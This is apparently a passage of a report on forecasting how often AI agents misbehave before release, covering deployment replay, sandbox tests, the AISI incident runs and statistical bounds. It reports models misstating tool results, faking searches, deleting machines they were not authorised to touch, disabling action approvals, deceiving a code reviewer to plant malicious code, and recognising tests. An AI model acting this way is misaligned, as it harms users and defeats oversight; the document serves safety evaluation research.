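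The study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, with four models from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4. It tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Eleven were mostly types of harmful content, such as harassment or unsafe advice about self-harm, and nine were mostly forms of dishonesty, such as claiming to have finished an unfinished task. The sample left out much of the work that most resembles an agent's, because it excluded business accounts, traffic from OpenAI's coding agent and conversations with attached files.

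The forecasts for GPT-5.4 are the strongest test because the researchers registered them before looking at the results, while the forecasts for earlier models were retrospective. They registered the first set on March 6, 2026, before the release. They then made the simulation more realistic and registered new forecasts on April 20, after the release but a day before anyone on the team inspected the outcomes.

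### How good were the forecasts?

The simulation was good at predicting the direction of large changes. Across nine content categories and three releases, the real rate rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 cases. The simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of them. OpenAI's existing test, a set of real prompts that had made earlier models misbehave, did so in 7.

Three of that test's six misses were ties that couldn't indicate a direction, because none of the models failed on the extremism prompts. Without extremism, the simulation was right in 9 out of 10 cases and the challenging prompts in 7, a much smaller lead. The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail* gives the simulation's accuracy as 92%, but that figure applies only to the large changes. Over all 27 comparisons, the simulation was right 20 times (74%) and the challenging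 prompts 16 times (59%).

Forecast and real rates were also strongly correlated, at 0.91 on a logarithmic scale over 60 pairs of category and release. Even a crude forecast can produce a high correlation, because some kinds of misbehaviour are always much more common than others. In the published GPT-5.4 figures, the simulation's forecasts correlate with the real rates at about 0.88, while GPT-5.2's old rates, with no forecasting at all, correlate with them at about 0.87.

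Assuming that nothing will change turned out to be hard to beat. Williams and colleagues scored each forecast with the negative log-likelihood, which is larger when a forecast made the observed count less probable. If the forecast rate is p, and graders flag K of N replies, the score is

−[K log p + (N − K) log(1 − p)]

The simulation had a better (lower) score than GPT-5.2's unchanged rates in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse. None of the three versions of the analysis, including the one with forecasts made before release, showed a statistically significant advantage for the simulation over unchanged rates. The simulation did better than the challenging prompts on average, but the researchers corrected an error in that comparison after seeing the results and don't treat it as a confirmatory test.

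The average hides some very good forecasts and some very bad ones. These five categories show the range, with rates per 100,000 replies.

| Misbehaviour | GPT-5.2, real | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating or inventing tool results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Helping with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Stating things it has reasoned are untrue | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
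| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The simulation correctly predicted that GPT-5.4 would misstate tool results about three times as often as GPT-5.2. A developer who assumed unchanged rates would have missed this increase. But the simulation also predicted that GPT-5.4 would state known falsehoods half as often, and that rate rose instead.

The simulation predicted rates better than assuming no change in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only 3 of the 9 that changed less. The researchers argue, fairly, that the large changes matter most. But comparing the two methods on those categories favors the simulation, because a forecast of no change is bound to do badly in categories chosen for having changed. A developer also doesn't know before launch which categories will change that much, and so has to decide whether to believe the simulation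 when it predicts a large change.

### The 21-fold miss

The least accurate GPT-5.4 forecast was for calculator hacking, in which the model uses its browser tool as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. It also predicted a steep fall in the rate, which instead tripled. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5 across all the forecasts, so this error was far from typical. Williams and colleagues say that errors of this size limit how far anyone can rely on the method in its current form.

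Calculator hacking is also one of the better arguments for replay, because it shows that replaying old conversations can reveal behaviour the previous model never showed. It first appeared with GPT-5.1, so GPT-5's logs held no examples of it, and weighting GPT-5's recorded failures would have given a forecast of zero. But those logs did contain the kinds of request that set it off. When the researchers later replayed GPT-5's conversations through GPT-5.1, they found the behaviour with an automated audit. They call this limited evidence of the audit's sensitivity, since it concerns one fairly common behaviour.

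### Where the errors came from

A forecast can fail because users' conversations have changed, or because the simulation doesn't reproduce the conditions under which the model really works. Williams and colleagues separated these causes by replaying GPT-5.4's own conversations through GPT-5.4. Write r(5.4 → 5.2) for the rate of misbehaviour when GPT-5.4 answers conversations taken from GPT-5.2, and r(5.4) for its real rate after release. Then

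r(5.4 → 5.2) / r(5.4) = [r(5.4 → 5.2) / r(5.4 → 5.4)] × [r(5.4 → 5.4) / r(5.4)]

The left-hand side is the forecast divided by the truth. The first bracket measures the effect of changing only the conversations, with the same model and simulation. The second compares a replay of GPT-5.4's real conversations with what the model actually did in them, so any gap comes from the simulation. The two errors can cancel. If changed conversations doubled a forecast and an unrealistic environment halved it, the forecast would still match the truth.

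The researchers had expected changed conversations to matter more than they did. Most of the largest errors, including the one for calculator hacking, came mainly from poor reproduction of the environment. With a perfectly reproduced environment, the worst error would have been a factor of about 2.5. They suspect the main problem was that the replays ran through different software from what serves ChatGPT, and they have since corrected this.

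Errors from the environment are also easier to detect before a launch, because a developer can replay the current model's traffic through the current model and see how far the results differ from the record. The developer can't check for changed conversations this way, because the new model's conversations don't exist yet. The developer can only look at how much conversations changed in earlier releases, or use the most recent logs, which the researchers think would reduce the error.

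The factor of 2.5 is reassuring for releases like these, but GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 powered the same chat product a few months apart, so e in the notation above was probably close to zero. The result is good evidence that ordinary requests to a chatbot change slowly, but it doesn't put a limit on how much they would change if the chatbot could pay bills.

### Simulating an agent's tools

Replaying an agent's run is harder than replaying a chat because an agent's next step depends on what its tools return. A coding agent might make hundreds of tool calls in one run, on files and servers that have since changed. Recreating their earlier state exactly is often impractical, and connecting an unreleased model to the live systems could cause the accidents the developer wants to forecast.

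Williams and colleagues had another model play the part of the tools. They used about 120,000 coding runs by OpenAI's own staff, all with a complete record of the code as it stood at the time. The simulating model could use four things to work out a realistic response:

- the original run, so that an identical command could return an identical result
- a copy of the code from the time of the task, in which it could safely run commands
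- a database of earlier tool calls and the responses they received
- read-only access to network services

To measure realism, the researchers showed a judge model the start of a run, followed by a real and a simulated continuation, and asked it to pick the real one. The judge picked the simulated one 11.6% of the time when the simulation used none of these resources and 49.5% of the time when it used all four, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Each resource they tested helped on its own, and the gains added up. When GPT-5.4 replayed its own runs, it also misbehaved at rates similar to the real ones.

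That makes replay look feasible for coding agents, at least when the new model works much like the old one. The researchers point out that the original run is less useful when the new model takes a different path. A more capable agent is more likely to do that. If it continues where its predecessor stopped, it will send commands that have no recorded response. The simulating model then has to make up a response, and whether it treats a forgotten token as still valid could determine whether the agent appears to delete a database.

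Failed tool calls need particular care in a simulation. Williams and colleagues say that unexpected tool failures often lead to misaligned behaviour, and several of the accidents with shells began with a refused login or a failed upload. A simulation in which every tool works would leave out these failures and probably make the agent look safer than it is. A reply to their forum post suggests that tool errors and unexpectedly edited files can also make a model suspect it is being tested.

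### Public chat logs as a substitute

Only the developer has the private logs, so an outside auditor needs another source of realistic conversations. Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection, through each of three GPT-5-series models. WildChat's makers collected the chats in 2023 and 2024 by offering free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in exchange for permission to publish them.

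Forecasts based on WildChat were not much worse than those based on recent private data, with an average error of a factor of 2.44 compared with 1.75. The WildChat forecasts were also right about which of two models would do better in a category 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Auditors usually can't see a model's private reasoning, which the graders used to detect dishonesty. Without it, the average error in the dishonesty categories rose from a factor of 2.5 to 3.1, but the difference was not statistically significant.

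This is probably the best evidence in the study that old requests stay useful. WildChat's users talked to much weaker models about two years earlier, and their conversations still gave a rough idea of how often GPT-5.4 would misbehave in ChatGPT. An auditor could also replay the same public conversations through several companies' models and compare the results, which isn't possible with any company's private logs. But the study tested WildChat only as a predictor of behavior in chat, and a collection of chats with GPT-3.5 contains no shell sessions or payments. The researchers say that public substitutes for agents' work would need a separate test.

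### Later forecasts in system cards

OpenAI has continued to use the method, although it has published few checks of its forecasts. It replayed GPT-5.4's conversations through GPT-5.5 before releasing the new model, and warned that both the traffic and OpenAI's own processing drift over time. The *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that the company couldn't fairly compare the GPT-5.5 forecasts with what happened because it had changed the simulation too much. As of that card in July 2026, GPT-5.4 was still the only release for which OpenAI had fixed its forecasts before seeing the results and then checked them in full.

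The simulation has improved. When OpenAI replayed GPT-5.5's chats through GPT-5.5, the median error was a factor of 1.2 for harmful content and 1.5 for misaligned behaviour such as dishonesty. OpenAI also began replaying the same GPT-5.5 conversations through both GPT-5.5 and the new GPT-5.6 Sol, and forecasting the change from the difference between the two simulations. If the simulation underestimates a behaviour equally for both models, the bias cancels out. Using this method, OpenAI forecast that harmful content would stay about the same overall, but that sexual content would rise from 0.05% to 0.07% of replies.

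For coding agents, the replays predicted that GPT-5.6 Sol would more often take actions that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to. When OpenAI monitored its staff's real use of the model, it saw an increase of similar size. In one incident, a user authorised the agent to delete three virtual machines (simulated computers on shared hardware). The agent couldn't find them, so it chose three others without asking, stopped the work running on them and may have destroyed unsaved changes. OpenAI stresses that such cases remained rare in absolute terms. In *GPT-5.6*, the blogger thezvi read the same card less charitably and thought the model's tendency to override users' restrictions was worrying enough to matter in everyday use.

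This success is the closest thing to a confirmed forecast for agents, but the replays did not rely only on old traffic. Some of the runs came from staff who were already using an early version of GPT-5.6 Sol, so the sample included some of the work that people give the new model. This makes the forecast more accurate but weaker as evidence of what can be predicted from the previous model's logs alone.

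OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which covers the company's next flagship model, reports a later agent replay. OpenAI replayed 54,218 coding tasks from its own staff through both GPT-5.6 Sol and Astra. Monitors flagged 73 of Sol's runs (0.135%) and 34 of Astra's (0.063%) for seriously objectionable actions. Both models faced the same requests, and the gap is too large to be chance alone, so this is good evidence that Astra behaves better on the kind of work that staff gave earlier models. However, Astra searched for credentials more often than Sol.

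The absolute figures call for caution. A judge model now picked the real run somewhat more often than the simulated one, choosing Astra's simulated runs 42.6% of the time. Astra's reasoning also mentioned being tested in 9.6% of the replays, compared with 0.76% of the original runs, although excluding tasks where either model mentioned it didn't change the comparison much. OpenAI describes the results as a signal about internal use, not a direct measure of what will happen with customers.

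One flagged run shows how a single action can create hazards that a replay never reaches. A user asked Astra to set up an hourly helper that would fix failing tests and merge the changes when they were ready. Astra let the helper use every available action in its connected chat, code and task systems, and turned off approval for individual actions. The replay ends with that turn, so it counts as one bad decision. In real use, the helper would run every hour with those permissions until somebody noticed.

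### Old requests with new tools

Replay has worked reasonably well when a new model does similar work with similar tools. For a release that adds a payment card, a developer could extend it by adding a simulated card to the old conversations. Where a clerk once asked which invoices were overdue, the new agent might offer to pay them, or pay them without asking. This test would estimate how often the agent uses its new tool on old requests, and it would give some of the tasks in e a partial precedent.

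That test would be harder to make realistic than a replay of coding runs. The logs contain no earlier payments to copy, so the simulating model would have to invent how the bank responds, what a forged invoice looks like and when a transfer fails. The test would also leave out the requests that clerks make only because the card exists.

The logs may hold some hints about those requests, because customers sometimes ask for things a product can't do. A developer could search for clerks who wrote "can you just pay it?" and were told how to pay it themselves. Many such messages would suggest that payments will be common after launch. A small number would be weaker evidence that demand will be low, because people soon stop asking for what they know they can't have, and they may never think of a project like the translation of Bun.

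GPT-5.6 Sol's forecast suggests that adding early traffic from the new agent would be a more dependable way to fill the gap. If the developer's own accounts staff used the third release for a few weeks, the logs would contain some supplier payments, and the developer could then give payments a weight. That weight might be large and uncertain, since a few dozen payments by careful employees would have to represent thousands by customers.

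## Can sandbox tests and red teams reveal hazards of real access?

A developer whose old logs contain no supplier payments can build a simulated bank and let the new agent pay invoices there. The developer can then stage a forged invoice or a leaked password a thousand times, without waiting for a customer to encounter one. But in a closed sandbox, the accounts, money and people that make these situations dangerous are all fake. Connecting the agent to real ones can cause the harm the test is meant to forecast. Williams and colleagues faced this dilemma when they replayed coding runs.

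### What a closed test leaves out and what an open one costs

A sandbox contains only what its builders put in it. They can copy a company's ledger easily enough, but a forgotten access token is harder to include because the people who could describe the system don't know the token matters. Jer Crane of PocketOS didn't know that his token could delete a storage volume, so a sandbox built from his description would have lacked the hazard that led to the loss of his database.

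The people an agent deals with are even harder to simulate. A simulated supplier sends the forged invoices that the developer wrote, but a real fraudster can read the accounting assistant's reply, work out why it refused and send a better forgery the next day.

A test on real accounts includes all of this, but measuring a harm rate that way means causing some of the harm. Suppose the assistant corrupts 25 ledgers per million tasks, as in the invented figures at the start. The precision of the estimate depends on the number of accidents observed, and an estimate within about a third of the true rate would require roughly ten corrupted ledgers, or about 400,000 tasks on real books. If the agent were a hundred times safer, the same precision would require 40 million tasks, and the test would still corrupt about ten ledgers.

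As a compromise, the developer could let the agent work on real accounts but intercept each payment just before it goes out. The developer could then count hazards and attempted harms without letting the harms happen, but wouldn't see what the bank or the fraudster would have done next. Using a real card with a $50 limit would keep the consequences real and cap the loss, but few criminals would bother to attack it.

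### The AISI runs of July 2026

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, ran a routine cyber evaluation to compare two cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that an agent tries to break into. It ran the challenge 122 times with seven models. AISI gave the agents internet access so that they could download tools. It also switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, the filters that normally block dangerous requests, to measure the most that the models could do.

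According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), agents in 10 of the 122 runs took 19 unsanctioned actions directed at real people and organisations. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project and to deceive the reviewer, who rejected the code. AISI has found no real-world harm, but says that human vigilance only narrowly prevented it in several cases. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR has also documented 44 incidents, in tests and elsewhere, in which agents acted against users' intentions, broke out of test environments or faked results.

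AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access, so they did not escape from a sandbox. It had judged the risk acceptable with earlier models, and it says it didn't revisit that judgement quickly enough as models improved. The testers made the same kind of mistake as a developer who relies on old logs, because they used their experience of earlier agents to estimate what a new one would do with the same access.

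AISI reports that the agents' unsanctioned activity began on July 25 and that the alert came on July 28. Stanciuc (2026), in *UK testers catch OpenAI and Anthropic agents misbehaving in the lab*, writes that the behaviour showed up because someone was watching, but by AISI's account the alert came from general security monitoring not designed to follow the evaluation. AISI stopped all the runs within an hour of the alert and is now checking its past evaluations for similar behaviour it may have missed.

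### Why 10 runs in 122 is not a failure rate

Ten runs in 122 is 8.2%, but that figure depends on which models AISI happened to run most often. Its counts imply this breakdown:

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 (Anthropic) | 43 | 9 | 21% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 35 | 1 | 3% |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0% |

The runs were also not independent. Most of the 19 actions came from a single line of activity by one agent, and later agents found and reused things that earlier agents had left on the internet. Treating each run as a separate trial would overstate the amount of evidence.

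The test conditions matter even more, because nobody sells these models in the configuration AISI tested, with open internet access and the cyber classifiers off, and few customers ask an agent to break into a network. AISI had also misconfigured the instructions in a number of runs, so the agent wrongly treated the challenge as impossible to solve without going beyond the intended task. The runs give a rough estimate of P(harmful action | task, permissions) in the harm-rate sum, for one unusual task with one unusual set of permissions. They don't measure how often that combination occurs among customers, which for released products is probably close to never. AISI says it cannot yet tell how likely the behaviour is in other contexts.

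The result is still relevant to ordinary products. Some agents behaved this way even when they had the instructions they needed to solve the challenge properly. Customers also set impossible tasks by accident, for instance by asking the accounting assistant to reconcile an account whose last statement is missing. Impossible tasks may make agents more likely to overstep, so the AISI runs are a good reason for developers to find out how common such tasks are, which no test can measure.

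### Hazards that nobody thought to test

AISI had not told the agents to avoid using the internet against real people. It says it was previously unclear whether models with alignment training needed such an instruction. A tester who doesn't foresee a behaviour won't forbid it or build a test for it. OpenAI's evaluations missed the failures of its long-running model in much the same way.

Tests built from past failures, such as OpenAI's challenging prompts, can also miss hazards that appear in real use. Between GPT-5 and GPT-5.1, the rate of extremist content in real ChatGPT use rose from about 0.1 to a still tiny 2.0 per 100,000 replies, according to Williams and colleagues. Neither model failed on any of the extremism prompts, so a developer watching only the test would not have seen the rise.

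Red teams do better than fixed prompts because people can adapt to what they see, but the teams have limited time and limited knowledge of customers' work. A security specialist may be skilled at injecting instructions into a web page but not know that accounts departments share one login during the year-end close.

Developers could ask AI models to propose scenarios that people miss, but the early evidence is discouraging. METR recently had models design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an article in *MIT Technology Review*. Models may already be more helpful at listing ways to lose money with a payment card, because that is easier than designing an evaluation that METR's researchers would want to use.

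### Test tasks are shorter and tidier than real work

METR's task suite shows how hard it is to build long tests. In January 2026, METR expanded the suite to 228 tasks, of which 31 would take a skilled person eight hours or more, up from 14 in the previous version (METR, 2026). The suite measures capability rather than hazards, but testing an agent's conduct on long tasks also requires building long tasks.

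Models soon outgrew the suite. Since May 2026, METR has warned on its page of estimates, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with these tasks. As models approached the ceiling, the estimates also depended more on how METR analysed the data. In March 2026, METR (2026) reported that fixing one modelling mistake had lowered its horizon estimates for recent models by up to 20%, with a smaller effect on earlier ones.

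METR has since added tasks that it estimates would take people far longer than those in its original suite, as well as more open-ended ones. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report this November 2026 update in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, but still describe capabilities as "getting harder to measure". Longer tasks are slow to build and to time, and a developer preparing a release may have only a few weeks.

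Even a suite of very long tasks wouldn't cover the accounting assistant's night of invoices. METR counts a task as long only if nobody could easily split it into independent pieces, so by that definition two hundred invoices are a short task done two hundred times. But the assistant processes them all in a single run, during which its context window fills up and compaction can lose its instructions. To test for these problems, developers need long runs as well as long tasks.

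METR's tasks are also tidier than most work. They are self-contained, have clear success criteria and can be scored automatically, while real jobs tend to involve other people and unstated background. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks. A tidy test may therefore leave out the missing files, unclear requests and uncooperative colleagues that give an agent reasons to improvise. The tasks also mostly cover software, machine learning and cybersecurity. In a January post on the limits of time horizons, METR (2026) notes that horizons for visual computer use were 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software. A good result on coding tasks would be weak evidence about an agent that has to click through a bank's website.

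Rare failures are also hard to measure. METR publishes the task lengths at which agents succeed 50% and 80% of the time, but not 99%, because measuring that would take many more tasks and a few broken ones could distort the result. The accounting assistant corrupts the ledger in 1 of every 2,000 unsupervised tasks. If a suite of capability tests can't measure a failure rate of 1 in 100, a general safety suite of the same size has little chance of measuring this much lower rate.

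Repeating the same tasks gives limited new information. METR found that, on tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, a GPT-5 agent always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had results that varied from run to run on the rest. If harmful behaviour also depends on the particular situation, a hundred runs of one scenario will mostly repeat what the first few showed, and the developer would learn more from a hundred different scenarios.

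### Models can recognise tests

A model that recognises a test may behave differently in it. Williams and colleagues measured recognition in GPT-5.2 in three ways. First, they gave a complete run to a separate copy of the model and asked whether the run came from an evaluation or real use. Second, a monitor searched the original model's reasoning for signs that it thought someone was testing its alignment. Third, a monitor looked for "metagaming", meaning any reasoning about the process that oversees or scores the model. The table shows the share of runs flagged each way.

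| Source of runs | Called an evaluation when asked | Reasoning mentions an alignment test | Metagaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real ChatGPT use | 5.4% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Scheming tests | 99.99% | 26.8% | 61.9% |
| Reward-hacking tests | 100% | 1.2% | 76.0% |
| SWE-Bench (coding) | 100% | 0% | 29.1% |
| AIME (mathematics) | 99.9% | 0% | 1.5% |

Scheming tests check whether a model secretly works against its users or developers, and reward-hacking tests check whether it cheats to get a good score. The detector flagged between 98.9% and 100% of runs across all the traditional evaluations in the study, including two private ones. Deployment simulation did much better on this measure, with 5.1% of replayed conversations flagged.

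The first column shows what the model can recognise when asked, which is more than it notices unprompted. The detector also saw each complete run, whereas a working agent sees only what has happened so far. Many of the cues were superficial, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called "solution.py", and a tester could easily remove some of them. In real use, most false alarms seem to have come from people trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork.

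How much recognition distorts a test depends on which column is closer to how often the model recognises tests. Suppose a model behaves perfectly whenever it recognises a test and otherwise misbehaves at a constant rate. If it recognises tests as often as the detector does, the measured rate would be about 86 times too low in the evaluation with 98.9% flagged, and zero in those with 100% flagged. If it recognises tests only when its reasoning mentions them, the measured rate in a scheming test would still be about 73% of the real rate. The true effect for GPT-5.2 could be anywhere in this range, because a model can recognise a test without mentioning it.

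An agent's belief that it is in a test could also raise the estimate, because an agent that thinks the people are invented may do things to them that it would not do to real ones. The test would then overstate the danger of ordinary use, although the same belief, when mistaken, would itself be hazardous in any agent that can reach real systems. AISI can't yet say when its agents understood that they were acting on the real internet, or to what extent they believed they were in a fictional exercise.

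Newer models may be making the problem worse. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the blogger thezvi quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra. He concludes that, without a change of course, future versions will always be aware that they are being tested. One comparison between two versions can't support "always", but it does suggest that developers shouldn't expect the problem to fade as models improve.

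### What tests do well

A single test run can prove that a failure is possible. Before July 2026, a developer could reasonably have doubted that a current agent would try to deceive a stranger to finish a task that didn't call for deception. The AISI runs removed that doubt, however often the behaviour turns out to occur. But 122 clean runs would not have shown that the behaviour was impossible.

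Tests also allow fair comparisons, because the developer can give two models the same tasks, tools and permissions. Real traffic rarely allows this, since customers may give the newer model harder work. In the AISI runs, some agents reused what others had left behind, so the runs were not independent. The gap between Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol would be unlikely to arise by chance in independent runs, but here it is better treated as a reason to investigate further than as a ranking.

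The third strength of sandbox tests is that they can reveal severe hazards that are too rare to appear in any log. Suppose an agent finds an unprotected master password in one task in 10 million and misuses it half the time. A developer would have to examine an average of 20 million real tasks to see one misuse. A tester who puts the password in the sandbox would see misuse in about half the runs.

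The test has then measured only the chance that an agent misuses the password once it has it. The developer still has to find out how often agents come across such passwords, and if that figure is off by a factor of 100, the estimated harm rate will be too.

### Why an attack success rate is not a frequency

Red teams usually report how often their attacks succeed. In deployment, the corresponding harm also depends on how often anyone attacks:

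harm rate from attacks = P(attack) × P(success | attack)

In the Trajectory Labs tests, 19% of injection attacks succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol with full access. If one in 10,000 real tasks met an attack of similar quality, the harm rate would be 1.9 per 100,000 tasks. If one in 100 did, it would be 190 per 100,000. The tests don't show which attack frequency is more realistic. Attackers also respond to results, so an agent that becomes known as easy to fool will probably attract more attempts, and more skilful ones, than it met in its first week.

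OpenAI's figures for its challenging prompts show that attack success rates in tests aren't proportional to real-world rates, so a developer can't estimate the real rate by dividing the test rate by a constant. The table compares two successive models on the test and in real use.

| Category | Test failures, GPT-5 → GPT-5.1 | Real rate per 100,000 replies, GPT-5 → GPT-5.1 | Test rate divided by real rate |
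|---|---|---|---|
| Violent wrongdoing | 1.8% → 4.1% | 35.2 → 19.7 | 51 → 208 |
| Hate | 11.7% → 15.9% | 11.4 → 38.0 | 1,026 → 418 |
| Harassment | 24.1% → 29.4% | 32.0 → 70.4 | 753 → 418 |
| Self-harm | 5.1% → 7.2% | 5.6 → 5.5 | 911 → 1,309 |

For GPT-5, the test overstated the real rate about 50 times for violent wrongdoing and about 1,000 times for hate. The factor also varied within a category. For violent wrongdoing, it quadrupled from one release to the next, because failures on the test more than doubled while the real rate fell by almost half. A developer relying on the test would have delayed or retrained a model that was improving in this respect. The test did get the direction of change right for hate and harassment, so its scores have some value as a warning.

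A more careful conversion works somewhat better. For each category, Williams and colleagues fitted a line relating three earlier models' test scores to their real rates, then used the line to predict GPT-5.4's real rate from its test score. These predictions were more accurate than deployment simulation in three of nine categories. Three points are very few for fitting a line, and data from more releases might improve the predictions. For a payment card, however, the developer would have no points, because no earlier model has both a test score and a record of real payments.

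### Behaviour that might appear only after release

All of this assumes that an agent would misbehave in a test if the test contained the right situation. *Risk reports need to address deployment-time spread of misalignment*, a post from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, questions that assumption. It argues that a model with largely good motives at launch could develop dangerous ones in use. The trigger might be a situation that is rare in testing, such as an especially ambitious real-world task, or one that arises only when the model clearly has real resources and influence. An honest and competent assessment before launch could then find nothing wrong, because the model's motives would still be largely good.

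Redwood Research calls this risk "quite unlikely right now" because current models are poor at long-term planning and at avoiding notice, but expects it to grow as models improve. It also considers the argument that if past deployments went well, deploying a somewhat more capable model in a similar setting probably will too. Redwood Research accepts that this would be fairly reasonable if the past deployments were representative, but thinks that rising capability weakens the argument. New tools and permissions would weaken it further, since the setting would no longer be similar.

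One objection is that this theory is very hard to test before launch. If an agent misbehaves only when it is really deployed, a clean sandbox result is no evidence against the theory, and no amount of testing would satisfy someone who believes it. The theory is then little help in deciding whether to release a particular model.

If the claim is true, however, developers should sometimes find kinds of misbehaviour in real traffic that they never saw in tests. Williams and colleagues looked for new kinds in about 700,000 of GPT-5.4's real ChatGPT replies and found none. They calculate that their audit would very probably have caught any that occurred in at least 0.003% of replies, provided that it detects every kind with ten or more examples in the sample. At a million replies a day, a new kind of misbehaviour could occur up to about 28 times a day and still be missed. The result also comes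 from chat, where a model has few of the resources that are supposed to bring the behaviour out.

Before launch, a developer could also run the same tasks in a series of increasingly realistic sandboxes and check whether misbehaviour becomes more common as the model finds it harder to tell that it is in a test. A flat rate wouldn't rule out a change once the model has real access, but a rising rate would be a strong reason not to trust the result from the least realistic sandbox.

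## How can hazard frequencies be set when there is no deployment history?

Suppose a few companies try the third release of the accounting assistant on 3,000 invoices, and none turns out to be forged. This pilot supports only a weak claim that forgeries are rare, because if 1 invoice in 1,000 were forged, a pilot of this size would still contain no forgeries about 5% of the time.

### What a clean pilot proves

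If a hazard arises independently in each task with probability p, the chance of n tasks without one is (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 0.05 and solving for p gives the 95% upper bound, which is roughly the highest rate that a clean pilot leaves plausible:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

After 3,000 tasks with no forged invoices, the upper bound on the hazard's rate is 1 in 1,000, so a million tasks after launch could still include 1,000 forged invoices. The same calculation gives a bound on the harm rate if the developer counts harms instead of hazards.

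Medical researchers call this the rule of three and use it for side effects that a drug trial didn't find. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends asking how thoroughly researchers looked for side effects, how many patients they studied and for how long, before relying on a count of zero. If nobody checked invoices for forgery during a pilot, the count would be zero even if some were forged.

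Kalra and Paddock apply the rule to driverless cars in *Driving to Safety*. The death rate on American roads is 1.09 per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that driverless cars are no worse, a developer would need 275 million miles without a death, which would take 100 cars about 12.5 years of driving day and night. Estimating the death rate to within 20% would take about 96 deaths and 8.8 billion miles. Reported crashes are far more common, so 1.6 million miles without one would show that the cars crash no more often than people do.

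Agents are easier to test at scale than cars because their tasks are quick and cheap to run. A developer can run three million simulated invoices in a few days, which would bring the bound down to 1 in a million. But the bound then depends on whether the simulation can be trusted. *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (Littlewood and Strigini, 2011) made the same point about conventional software. Faster computers had made very long test runs feasible, and testing was now limited by how far people could trust the test environment and the program that judged the results.

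Their earlier paper, *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (1993), gives the classic treatment of failure-free testing. In their analysis, an observer with no particular prior belief who has watched a program run for some time without failing should give it a 50% chance of running for the same time again without failing. After 3,000 tasks without a failure, the chance of completing m more without one is 3,000 / (3,000 + m), which is 0.3% for a million more. They concede that such complete ignorance is unrealistic.

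Both calculations assume that launch resembles the pilot. According to the 1993 paper, nobody then knew how to test a program in one environment and predict its reliability in another. This is harder when the release itself changes who uses the agent and for what tasks.

The tasks also have to be independent. Three thousand invoices in the same layout from one company are closer to a single test repeated many times. According to *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022), an assessor who doubts that tests are independent can reach a point where more clean results lower justified confidence, unless the software might be free of faults. This may be because a very long clean record starts to look like the same easy test passing repeatedly.

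A pilot that finds no failures also covers only the hazards that testers looked for. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) bounds the chance that the next output contains a failure substantively different from all earlier ones, and updates the bound after each output. A simple estimate of this chance, called Good–Turing, is the number of kinds of failure seen exactly once divided by the number of tasks. If six kinds of failure each appeared once in 3,000 tasks, the estimated chance of a new kind on the next task would be 1 in 500. The paper's bound held about as often as intended on synthetic data.

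### Updating from a prior

Developers usually know something about a hazard before the pilot starts. They can express it as a prior, a probability distribution over the possible rates, and update it with the pilot's results. The gamma distribution makes this easy because its two parameters, a and b, act like a events already seen in b tasks. After x events in n further tasks, the average estimate is

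(a + x) / (b + n)

If a prior counts as one event in 1,000 tasks, a pilot of 3,000 tasks with no events lowers the estimated frequency to 1 in 4,000. If one forged invoice turns up during the pilot, the estimate is instead 2 in 4,000, or 1 in 2,000, which is still half the original estimate.

The strength of the prior matters as much as its average. All the priors in this table start at 1 in 1,000.

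| Prior | After 3,000 clean tasks | After one event in 3,000 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 events in 100 tasks | 1 in 31,000 | 1 in 2,800 |
| 1 event in 1,000 tasks | 1 in 4,000 | 1 in 2,000 |
| 10 events in 10,000 tasks | 1 in 1,300 | 1 in 1,200 |

A single forged invoice multiplies the final estimate by 11 under the weakest prior but barely changes it under the strongest. A developer who reports only "we assumed 1 in 1,000" has therefore left out how strong the prior was. The average can also look reassuring even when the upper bound is much higher. For the middle prior, the 95% upper bound after a clean pilot is about 1 in 1,300, three times the average.

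A very low estimate after a short pilot has to come mostly from the prior. Littlewood and Strigini describe a program with a 50% chance of running for a million hours without failing. To believe this after 1,000 hours of testing without failure, an observer must have almost believed it before testing began. They also report that the British nuclear industry never allowed the assumed failure rate of safety-critical software to fall below 1 in 10,000 demands. An agent's developer could set a similar minimum for hazard estimates, however favourable the prior.

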